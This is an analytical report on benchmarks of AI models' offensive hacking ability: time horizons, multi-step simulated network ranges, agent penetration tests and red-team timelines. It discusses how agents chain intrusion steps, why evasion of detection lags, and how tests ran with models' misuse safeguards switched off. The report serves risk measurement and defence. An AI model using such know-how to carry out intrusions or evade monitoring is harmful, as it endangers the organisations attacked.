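In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since the first reasoning models in late 2024. Doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by nearly six. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks over roughly the same period.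 The agreement supports the finding of rapid growth, although many of the same models appear in both trends.

Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either estimate predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Running out of long tasks

AISI also could not tell how far above the trend the two models were. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit.

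Calculating a model's horizon requires that it fail some tasks. As with Cybench, a model that solves every task gets only a lower bound, and a horizon of 50 hours fits its results as well as one of 500. AISI reports that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are too high to calculate horizons. The limit makes the newest models fail often enough to be measured, so the resulting horizons describe only how they perform under that limit.

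Six tasks are also a small sample. If a model always succeeded on 80% of the possible tasks of this length and always failed on the other 20%, about a quarter of random six-task sets would contain only tasks it could solve. Repeating the same six tasks would not reveal the weakness. AISI has timed only a few people on these six, so the estimates of human solve times are least certain at the task lengths the leading models have reached.

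A human expert can take far longer on a task than an AI does. GPT-5.5 solved one of the 12-hour tasks, a reverse-engineering problem, in 10 minutes and 22 seconds at a cost of $1.73, according to *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking*. That is about 70 times as fast as the human expert, compared with the "several times" that METR reports as typical for software.

Shorter tasks can be harder for AI than longer ones. In AISI's earlier tests, which allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It later got a perfect score on the six longest tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI had received a stronger version of the model between the two tests, which may explain some of the difference. Any remaining difference would come from the model failing tasks that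 need deep knowledge but take an expert less than a full day.

### Extending the trend to a week and a month

Readers naturally want to know when AI systems will manage a week or a month of expert hacking work. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the answer is

months needed = doubling time × log2(target horizon / current horizon)

A working week of 40 hours is 12.5 times Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 3.2 hours, or 3.64 doublings. At 5.7 months per doubling, reaching it would take about 21 months. A working month of 167 hours is 5.71 doublings away, or about 33 months. The table shows how much these estimates change with the starting point and the doubling time.

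| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months to a 40-hour week | Months to a 167-hour month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 hours | 9.8 months | 36 | 56 |
| 3.2 hours | 5.7 months | 21 | 33 |
| 3.2 hours | 4.7 months | 17 | 27 |
| 10.5 hours | 5.7 months | 11 | 23 |

The models with these starting horizons came out in February 2026, so raising the token budget moves the projected date for a horizon of one 40-hour week from about November 2027 to about January 2027. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay reaching any given horizon by 11 to 15 months, if the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

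The word "week" is also ambiguous. Peters wrote in July 2025 that a six-minute horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years. If the horizon doubles every five months, it would reach the 40 hours of a working week in three and a half years and the 168 hours of a calendar week in four and a half. The appropriate target is 40 hours, because a horizon measures labour.

This calculation shows what follows if the rate stays constant, and should not be taken for a forecast. AISI stresses that its own fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and its estimate of the rate nearly halved within three months. The calculation also assumes that the relationship between human time and AI success holds far beyond the longest tasks in the studies. Nobody in these studies timed an expert on a 40-hour hacking task, let alone a 167-hour one, and work that long may depend on planning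 and memory in ways that a 6-hour puzzle does not.

The projected growth was already too slow to match the models of April 2026. If the 50% horizon doubled every 5.7 months, it would have grown from 3.2 hours to 4.1 in two months. With b = 0.6, a model with a 4.1-hour horizon should succeed on about 36% of eight-hour tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had only one failure between them on AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI's human times are not the same as Lyptus's, but the difference would have to be very large to account for that gap.

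Models have improved further since then. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which has no planted flaw. After that, on 1 December 2026, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Neither model's result gives a new horizon in hours. If a model did reach a 40-hour horizon in January 2027, a suite that stops at 12 hours could not confirm it.

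### Inferring human times from AI results

Timing experts on week-long tasks would be slow and very expensive. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Mila research institute in Quebec, propose an alternative. They estimate how long a task would take a person based on which AI models succeed at it.

They start with a model from educational testing, which gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty:

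P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here a measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. The researchers find the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of successes and failures. These difficulties have no unit, so the researchers convert them to human time using METR's 170 software tasks, for which they have human times. They fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The line explains 81% of the variation, and each extra point of difficulty corresponds to about 2.3 times as much human time. They then use the line to estimate a human time for each new task.

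On Cybench, 92.3% of the inferred times were between half and double the recorded first solve time. The inferred times are less accurate than that figure suggests, because they explained only 45% of the variation. Liu and colleagues also had to leave out every challenge that no model solved, because its difficulty can't be reliably estimated from failures alone. The method is therefore least useful for long tasks, which are also the tasks most lacking in human times.

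The match with first solve times is also weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's human times come from professionals working on unfamiliar tasks, while Cybench's come from the fastest of many teams. If ordinary experts need ten times as long as the fastest team, BRIDGE's times for Cybench are about ten times too short as estimates of expert time, even though they match the first solve times. That would mean AI systems are better at these puzzles than at software tasks that take humans equally long. BRIDGE cannot detect such a difference because it converts difficulty into hours at the rate that holds for METR's software tasks.

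The method is also somewhat circular when used for forecasting. Liu and colleagues find that horizons double about every six months and present this as independent support for METR. But they rely on METR's trend to justify fitting a straight line, arguing that because ability rises steadily over time and METR's horizon grows exponentially, ability should rise in step with the logarithm of the horizon. The success data from other benchmarks are new evidence about how fast models improve, but the conversion from ability to hours relies on METR's human times.

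For cyber risk, inferred times would cause the most serious problem if someone used them to test whether AI systems fail more on tasks that take people longer. A task gets a long inferred time because AI systems fail on it, so the test would show this link whether or not it holds for the times people actually take. A challenge like the earlier one with the graphical window would get a long human time even if people solved it quickly.

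The study also gives reason for caution about Peters's approach of asking an AI model to estimate human times. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to do this for Cybench, and the models put the challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the first solve times. Their estimates might still be closer than the first solve times to what an ordinary expert needs, but only timing more people would show whether they are.

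### Challenges that had defeated assisted novices

All of these studies measure what an AI system can do alone. Another way to see the change is to return to challenges that people had already attempted with AI help. The American research organisation RAND had run an experiment in which novices and more technical users, some with a security background, worked on capture-the-flag challenges for up to eight hours with access to the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

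In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers wrote simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only minimally, when a program hung.

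These times cannot go on a horizon scale. Eight hours was the participants' time limit, and most of them gave up or ran out of time on the harder challenges. The agent's hour is its running time, and the comparison includes no expert times. The retest is a good measure of how much the user still has to contribute. In 2025 a person had to understand a chatbot's suggestions and carry them out, whereas the 2026 agent did both. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install the agent could now solve these challenges, although they did not bring back novices to test this.

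One run was also easier than it should have been because a model found and used progress that another model had left on the target. The researchers treat this as a risk in its own right, because a real system that its owners have only partly repaired could offer the same shortcut. None of the challenges had anyone watching for an attack or trying to stop it, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that further tests need active defenders.

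## Attacks on simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent attacks the one program or website that hides the flag. A cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks, has many machines and a goal that takes many steps to reach, such as control of the whole network. The agent has to decide where to go next, often on partial evidence, and keep track of what it has found, because a discovery on one machine may matter on another much later. It also has to notice when an early assumption was wrong and try something else.

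AISI reported results on two such ranges in spring 2026. "The Last Ones" imitates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. Its 32 steps run from studying the network to taking it over completely. "Cooling Tower" imitates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. Both ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, so neither tests breaking in.

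AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that The Last Ones would take people 20 hours. AISI has timings for some of its single tasks, but this figure is a judgement of how long the whole attack would take. Most of the estimates METR's researchers made for software tasks fell within a factor of four of the true length. If AISI's estimate is about as reliable, the real figure could be anywhere from 5 to 80 hours. AISI leaves its simulated networks out of its time horizons because two are too few to fit a curve.

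### Results on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, but progress had been fast. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises figures that the NCSC published in March 2026 for a simulated attack on an enterprise. In 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65.

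Claude Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 by May. That month, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the range. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish its weights, had also completed it by then.

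| Model | Full completions | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading US models, July | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate between 7% and 65%, and a result of 6 in 10 with a true rate between 26% and 88%. The two Mythos results alone would therefore not establish that the newer version was better.

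Cooling Tower gives clearer evidence of improvement. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish it, and neither could GPT-5.5. According to AISI's account of Mythos and The Decoder's of GPT-5.5, both got stuck in the office-computing part of the network before reaching the industrial controls, so their failures did not show whether they could attack the controls. The newer Mythos checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first completions by any model.

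Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times AISI's limit for single tasks. A larger budget helps a model less if it has stalled. AISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped advancing. A stall could mean that the model lacks the skill for one step, or that it cannot sustain a long plan. Giving the model that step as a separate task would help show which explanation is right.

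### How success rates multiply along a chain

If the 20 hours of expert time were spread evenly over the 32 steps, each step would take about 38 minutes. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours in the Lyptus study. On the flatter of the two curves used earlier (b = 0.6), a model with that horizon succeeds on about 80% of 38-minute tasks, so each step seems well within Opus 4.6's ability.

The difficulty comes from having to succeed at every step. If an attack has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success and only one try, the chance of finishing is 0.8^10, or 11%. For 32 steps, it is 0.08%.

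If the model gets three independent tries at each step, its chance of failing a step falls from 20% to 0.8%. It then completes ten steps 92% of the time and 32 steps 77% of the time. If The Last Ones instead counts as a single 20-hour task, the same horizon curve gives about 17%. The predicted success rate for the same model and horizon is therefore 0.08%, 17% or 77%, depending on how the calculation divides the work and how many tries it allows.

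Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, compared with 4 in the chain calculation with one try per step and about 28 in the one with three independent tries. Retrying evidently helped, but much less than it would have if every new try had an independent 80% chance of success.

Long chains also magnify small improvements. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of getting through each one, retries included, to finish 3 times in 10, and a 98.4% chance to finish 6 times in 10. It could therefore double its completion rate by cutting its failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%, which would barely change its scores on separate tasks.

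The steps are probably not equally hard. In April, Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts completed about 18 steps on average, as inferred from its overall average of 22. If the steps were equally hard, the failed attempts would have averaged about 12. Mythos Preview's main obstacles therefore seem to come late in the attack, and a model's completion rate could rise suddenly if it learned to overcome one or two of them.

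### CyScenarioBench

Irregular's CyScenarioBench also tests whether a model can carry an attack through many stages. In early 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the benchmark's scenarios, although Irregular let it take up to 1,000 actions per run and it scored 86% and 72% in two groups of single tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had also completed none. Irregular judged that the earlier model knew the individual techniques but could not reliably put them in order and adapt when something failed.

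The zeros are weaker evidence of poor planning than they look, because a model that usually completes individual steps can still fail most long scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex's two scores average 79%. A model with a 79% chance of completing each step would complete a ten-step scenario about 9% of the time. With one attempt at each of ten such scenarios, it would have a 37% chance of completing none. Irregular's observations of the failed runs are better evidence of poor planning. GPT-5.3-Codex often found a plausible way in, but then failed to keep its reasoning coherent between stages or to change course when an early assumption proved wrong.

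Later models overcame much of this weakness within months. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 completed more scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* give the figures for two later OpenAI models.

| Model | Network attack tasks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion tasks | Scenarios completed at least once | Average scenario success |
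|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 | 59% |

Scores vary when the same model is scored again, so small differences in the table mean little. When Irregular rescored GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison with GPT-6 Astra, its three single-task scores were 94%, 85% and 51%, and its scenario average was 27%. The scenario average doubled between the two models, a much larger change than this variation. A modest gain in reliability would produce about the same increase. Over ten steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 88% to 95% raises the chance of finishing from 28% to 60%.

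Scores for evasion, which means avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools, stayed close to 50% while scores for the other two groups of tasks reached 100%. GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the 22 single challenges, and both must have been evasion challenges because it had perfect scores in the other groups. Irregular had also found that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when it had to make quick decisions, which an attacker may need to do once a defender starts to respond.

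### A hardened network without a planted route

The Last Ones contains a route that its designers left for the attacker to find. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with no route left in deliberately. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. The agent's goal was to gain administrative control of the systems in the research part of the network.

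AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it might have succeeded with more time or tokens. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck.

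*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, and cost a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Besides applying known techniques, the models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, something AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The much-quoted figure of about five hours is for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that setting those five hours against the five months of human work, as some coverage did, compares breaking into a network with building one. A useful comparison would need the time expert attackers take on the same range.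 AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference, so the result does not give either model a time horizon.

Several conditions made the range easier than its designers intended. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had planned. The models had no login details, but they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is better evidence about spreading through a network than about entering one from outside. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately in the next version. It had also turned off one Windows protection that worked badly on the simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

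The network was also small and, unlike those of most companies, had no cloud services or real users. This could make it easier or harder to attack than a real one, because a larger network takes longer to explore, but old systems and careless users give an attacker more openings. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do, since better agent software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve it. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so members of the public using the released versions should not expect the same help.

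Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra on real products, again with no planted flaws, had more mixed results. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category, and Irregular concluded that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This is compatible with its success on Zero Energy, because an attacker on a network can look for a weakness in any of its systems or in the connections between them, rather than having to defeat the defences of one well-protected product.

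### The effect of missing defenders

Zero Energy's machines ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was there to investigate an alert, trace the intruder or shut off access. The Last Ones was easier still because it had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. On both ranges, an agent could keep trying after failures until it ran out of time or tokens.

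On a watched network, each failed try might also be the last. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds and d the chance that a failed try leads to detection and ends the operation. With up to three tries per step,

P(step) = p(1 + r + r²), where r = (1 − p)(1 − d)

Here r is the chance that a try fails without ending the operation. The chance of finishing the attack is P(step) raised to the number of steps. The table uses p = 80% throughout.

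| Chance that a failed try ends the operation | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 77% |
| 5% | 82% | 54% |
| 50% | 30% | 2% |
| 100% | 11% | 0.08% |

The expert time is the same in every row, but the number of mistakes the attacker can survive varies. An attack's chance of success therefore depends on retries and detection as well as task length. Allowing fewer mistakes lowers the chance of success more for the longer chain because the attacker has more opportunities to fail.

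Retrying also helps less where detection is likely. When each failed try has a 5% chance of ending a ten-step attack, unlimited tries raise the chance of success from 82% to 88%. At 50%, they raise it only from 30% to 31%. Some of the progress models make with larger token budgets on undefended ranges probably comes from retrying, and that part would carry over poorly to a network with alert defenders.

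The calculation favors the attacker because it ignores alerts from successful actions. If every try, successful or not, carried a 5% risk of ending the operation, the ten-step attack would succeed only about half the time. The calculation also assumes that tries are independent, but Opus 4.6's results suggest they are not. A cautious agent, though, might stop after a failure, wait and choose a quieter approach, which would lower the risk but take longer.

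None of these range results gives a realistic value for d. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC said in March that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Irregular's evasion scores suggest that this weakness continues, but a 52% success rate on evasion tasks does not mean that defenders would catch 48% of failed tries, because they might miss an alert or respond too late. In April AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI had tested by December, still had no team responding to attacks.

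This omission matters more for some targets than for others. A small company with no security staff may be about as passive as The Last Ones, and a model that finishes the range most of the time is already a serious threat to such a company. An organisation whose staff investigate alerts around the clock would give the same model far fewer chances to recover from a mistake. Counting the alerts each run would have triggered on such a network would be a useful first step towards estimating d, even before AISI adds defenders who respond.

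## Penetration tests and red-team exercises on live organisations

Unlike the simulated networks in the previous section, real organisations have employees and often security staff. Many pay professionals to attack their networks and report what they find. These authorised attacks are mainly penetration tests and red-team exercises.

In a penetration test, the testers look for as many weaknesses as they can in a fixed number of hours. In a red-team exercise, they imitate a real adversary and try to reach a set goal over weeks or months without being noticed. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a standard method for red-team exercises, notes that penetration tests often examine a single system in isolation, while a red-team exercise also tests an organisation's people and procedures. Only a small "control team" inside the organisation knows the exercise is happening.

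Neither penetration tests nor red-team exercises directly measure how long an attack takes. In a penetration test, testers work for a fixed time and count what they find. A red-team exercise has a goal, but the organisers still largely set its schedule in advance.

### Ten professionals and an AI agent on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of people and AI agents on a live network. The researchers recruited ten security professionals to test a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional had four days of access and up to ten hours of active work. The researchers also tested several AI agents, including their own program, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other agents. ARTEMIS ran for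 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

The ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses that the researchers validated, and each professional had between 3 and 13 valid findings. Scores depended on how serious each weakness was and how much technical skill it took to find and exploit. One version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the professionals.

| Rank of 15 | Participant | Valid findings | Score |
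|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The second-place result does not depend much on how the researchers weighted the score. That version of ARTEMIS would still have come second if scored on seriousness alone, and third if scored on technical difficulty alone.

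The better version cost $59 an hour to run, and the cheaper version, which came seventh, cost $18. The researchers compare these figures with about $60 an hour for a professional, based on an average American salary. By that measure, the better version saved almost nothing. But it was much cheaper than the participants, who were each paid a flat $2,000, or about $200 an hour for ten hours. The agents' costs exclude the staff who watched them throughout and the work of checking false reports. Two of the better version's 11 reports were invalid, as were five of the cheaper version's 11.

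CyAgent, which came last, is the agent program from the original Cybench study. On Cybench's competition puzzles, GPT-5 solved 45.9% of challenges with CyAgent and 48.6% with ARTEMIS, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Despite these similar scores, the two systems finished eight places apart on the live network. CyAgent probably ranked lower partly because it ended its own run after just under two hours.

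### Ten hours of work as a measure of skill

Every professional found at least one critical weakness, one that gave control of a system or administrator-level access. This reflects the network's weakness more than the professionals' skill. Eight of the ten found the same one, which the researchers gave the lowest possible difficulty rating. ARTEMIS missed it because the agent had trouble with graphical interfaces, like the agent that could not open a window in the campus competition. On another machine, the professionals gave up when their browsers would not load a page, while ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, found a critical weakness.

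The time participants spent actively working did not correlate with their success, but this is only weak evidence against using human working time as a measure of difficulty. With ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The researchers also counted someone as active only if they had typed within a three-minute window, which excluded long spells of reading or thinking. And the winner had done a good deal of research on the network before timing began.

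The result also concerns differences between testers, not tasks. The best professional scored more than four times as much as the weakest within the same ten-hour limit. A skilled tester can find more in six hours than a weaker one finds in ten, even if both would find more with more time.

ARTEMIS ran an average of 2.8 agents in parallel, so it did roughly 28 agent-hours of work in its ten hours. When it found something promising, it could assign an agent to it immediately, whereas one of the strongest professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

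In a follow-up, Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found but it had missed. It then found each one at least once. The researchers conclude that it had more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting one. If so, an expert's time to complete a known task would not capture the main difficulty, because the expert already knows from the task description that there is something to find.

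These results come from one university and from AI models that are now more than a year old. All ten professionals succeeded, which would be possible, though unlikely, even if professionals like these succeeded only 69% of the time. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so in this respect the real network was as undefended as the simulated ones.

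### The twelve-week minimum in European law

Official red-team exercises are much longer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires significant banks to undergo a "threat-led penetration test" at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). Despite the name, this is a red-team exercise. Article 11 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires the test's active phase, in which testers attack the organisation's live systems, to last at least 12 weeks. The ECB's framework has the same minimum.

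| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| Preparation, including agreeing the scope and hiring testers | Up to 6 months |
| Gathering intelligence on the target and likely attackers | About 4 weeks |
| Writing the test plan | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Active testing | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports and a joint replay of the attack | Up to 10 weeks |

A test that used all the time allowed for preparation and reporting would take about a year, including 12 weeks of active testing. The deadlines for a summary and a plan to fix the problems fall after that year.

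The 12-week minimum is a rule based on experience with earlier exercises, not a measurement of how long attacks take. The European Commission says that testers need enough time to carry out every phase of an attack and reach their objectives. A team that reached its objectives in the third week would still have to meet the minimum.

The 12-week minimum is also a poor measure of labour. An external team must have at least a manager and two testers, and must carry out at least three attack scenarios. Over 12 weeks, three people working 40 hours a week would put in 1,440 hours, or 480 per scenario. If each spent one eight-hour day a week on the exercise, the total would be 288 hours.

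### A three-month exercise in the United States

A published exercise with timed stages gives a better idea of how the weeks are spent. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a report by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an exercise that the agency ran over about three months at the request of an organisation that operates critical infrastructure.

| Point in the exercise | What happened |
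|---|---|
| Before entry | The team studied the organisation, and its first attempt to get in failed |
| Within 1 week of entry | It had reached several servers and secured lasting access to four |
| About 2 weeks after entry | It controlled a server that manages accounts across the Windows network |
| Later weeks | It pursued more sensitive systems, lost access to some machines and worked to keep others |
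| Near the end | It reached a monitoring display for industrial equipment but had too little time to go further |

The team gained broad control of the Windows network about two weeks after entry. It spent much of the remaining time reaching particular targets. For several weeks it kept access to administrators' workstations, hoping that somebody would connect one to a separate, more sensitive network. As far as the team could tell, this never gave it access to another network.

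Defenders also slowed the team down by cutting off much of its access over several weeks, leaving it with only four machines and forcing it to spend time rebuilding its position. CISA had partly caused this delay by reporting the flaw the team had used to get in, which it considered too serious to keep from the organisation. The defenders began searching for intruders after this warning, which criminals would not have sent. Later, the two sides agreed that the defenders would watch without interfering, which made the rest of the exercise easier than a real attack on an alert organisation.

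In another exercise, CISA spent about eight months in 2023 testing a large federal agency (CISA, 2024). It intended the first part to show how long a sophisticated attacker could remain inside. After five months the security team had not discovered the intrusion, so CISA told them about it and spent the last three months helping them improve. The dwell time was at least five months, because the testers chose when to end it. Some system administrators had spent weeks looking into strange activity, but the security team did not know about their investigation.

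### Which weeks would shrink if labour were cheap

These exercises combine several kinds of delay. Cheap, fast AI labour would shorten some of them much more than others.

| What takes the time | Example | Effect of cheap labour |
|---|---|---|
| Research and planning | About four weeks of intelligence gathering in European tests | Large reduction |
| Searching systems and spreading | The first two weeks after entry in CISA's three-month exercise | Some reduction |
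| Rebuilding lost access | Several weeks of contest with defenders | Faster repairs, but defenders still influence the pace |
| Staying hidden | Keeping activity within normal patterns | Less planning time, but little change to deliberate delays |
| Waiting for people or systems | Weeks of watching administrators' workstations | Almost none |
| Approvals and reports | Up to six months of preparation in European tests | Some reduction, but real attackers skip these anyway |

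Staying hidden takes time because haste can look abnormal. In the three-month exercise, defenders discovered one compromised system because somebody was using a privileged login at unusual times and for unusually long periods. An agent that can work all night may therefore have to wait until morning to avoid detection. European testers must also consider the risk of detection when they choose the order and timing of their attacks. None of these sources includes an estimate of how much time attackers lose by deliberately working slowly.

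How long a team waits can depend entirely on someone else's routine. At the federal agency, the team took full control of the Windows network only after a senior administrator had logged in to a machine it was watching. A faster team would have been ready sooner, but it would still have had to wait for the administrator to log in.

If work and waiting do not overlap, the effect of faster labour is

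elapsed time = waiting time + labour time / speed-up

Suppose a 12-week exercise consists of four weeks of work and eight of waiting. Agents that worked six times as fast would finish in 8.7 weeks, a saving of 28%, and however fast they worked, the exercise would still take at least eight weeks. With eight weeks of work and four of waiting, agents that were six times as fast would finish in 5.3 weeks. CISA's reports give calendar time rather than working hours, so they don't show which example is more realistic.

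Cheap labour would also make waiting less expensive. A human team that waits weeks for an administrator to log in must be paid for that time or given other work. An AI agent could check for the login at very little cost, and many agents could wait inside different organisations at once. Each intrusion might take nearly as long as before, but a single group could run many more of them.

### Help, consent and safety limits

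Exercises can also be shorter than a real attack because the testers get help. The ECB notes that real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the legal and ethical limits that testers must follow. When testers get stuck or run short of time, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system. A real attacker might have to spend time getting the same access, so the length of a test with several leg-ups may understate the work a real attack would take.

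Without such help, testers can run out of time. In a 2022 exercise, CISA (2023) had a viable plan for reaching a second sensitive system, but the assessment ended before it could carry out the plan. An attacker with another month might have reached that system.

Help also affects how to read the results of CISA's latest published exercises. SC Media's *CISA red team finds critical infrastructure vulnerabilities* says that in August 2026 the agency reported on simultaneous tests of two organisations, one in government services and the other in the water sector. CISA eventually took full control of both networks. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that defenders at one organisation stopped the first intrusion within minutes, and that testing then continued on the assumption that an attacker had already got in. The other organisation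 did not know about the intrusion until CISA told it, according to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026). Counting only final outcomes would make the two look equally vulnerable, although one had forced the attackers to start again.

The organisations that undergo these tests are not a random sample. The ECB designed its framework for important institutions with fairly mature technology and security, and CISA ran its three-month exercise because the organisation asked for it. Such cases are a poor guide to how long an attack on a small firm with no security staff would take.

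Safety rules also exclude parts of a real attack. European testers may not destroy equipment without authorisation or intentionally interrupt critical services, and the ECB wants contracts to forbid blackmail and bribery. In the university study, participants could not try to deceive staff. CISA simulated ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files until it pays, but did not encrypt any files. These exercises can show how long a team took to get into a position to do serious damage, but not how long doing the damage would take.

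## Incident-response statistics on real intrusions

Unlike a red-team exercise, a real intrusion has no length set in advance, and intruders don't report how long they worked. Most public figures on the timing of real attacks come from incident-response companies, which organisations call in after a break-in. Each company summarises a year of investigations in a few medians and averages, which people then cite as the length of a typical attack.

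### How investigators build the figures

Investigators build a timeline from whatever traces the intruder left, such as login records, network logs and altered files. Dwell time runs from the earliest trace until somebody notices the intrusion. Other measures run from the same trace to an event such as the first theft of data. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), the company's Unit 42 investigators needed at least two separate sources of evidence in 87% of their cases, and as many as ten in complex ones.

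Some cases do not yield a usable timeline. For *Nowhere, man* (2026), Sophos researchers sorted the data from each case into 52 fields, asked the lead investigators about gaps, and excluded the cases they could not clarify, which left 661.

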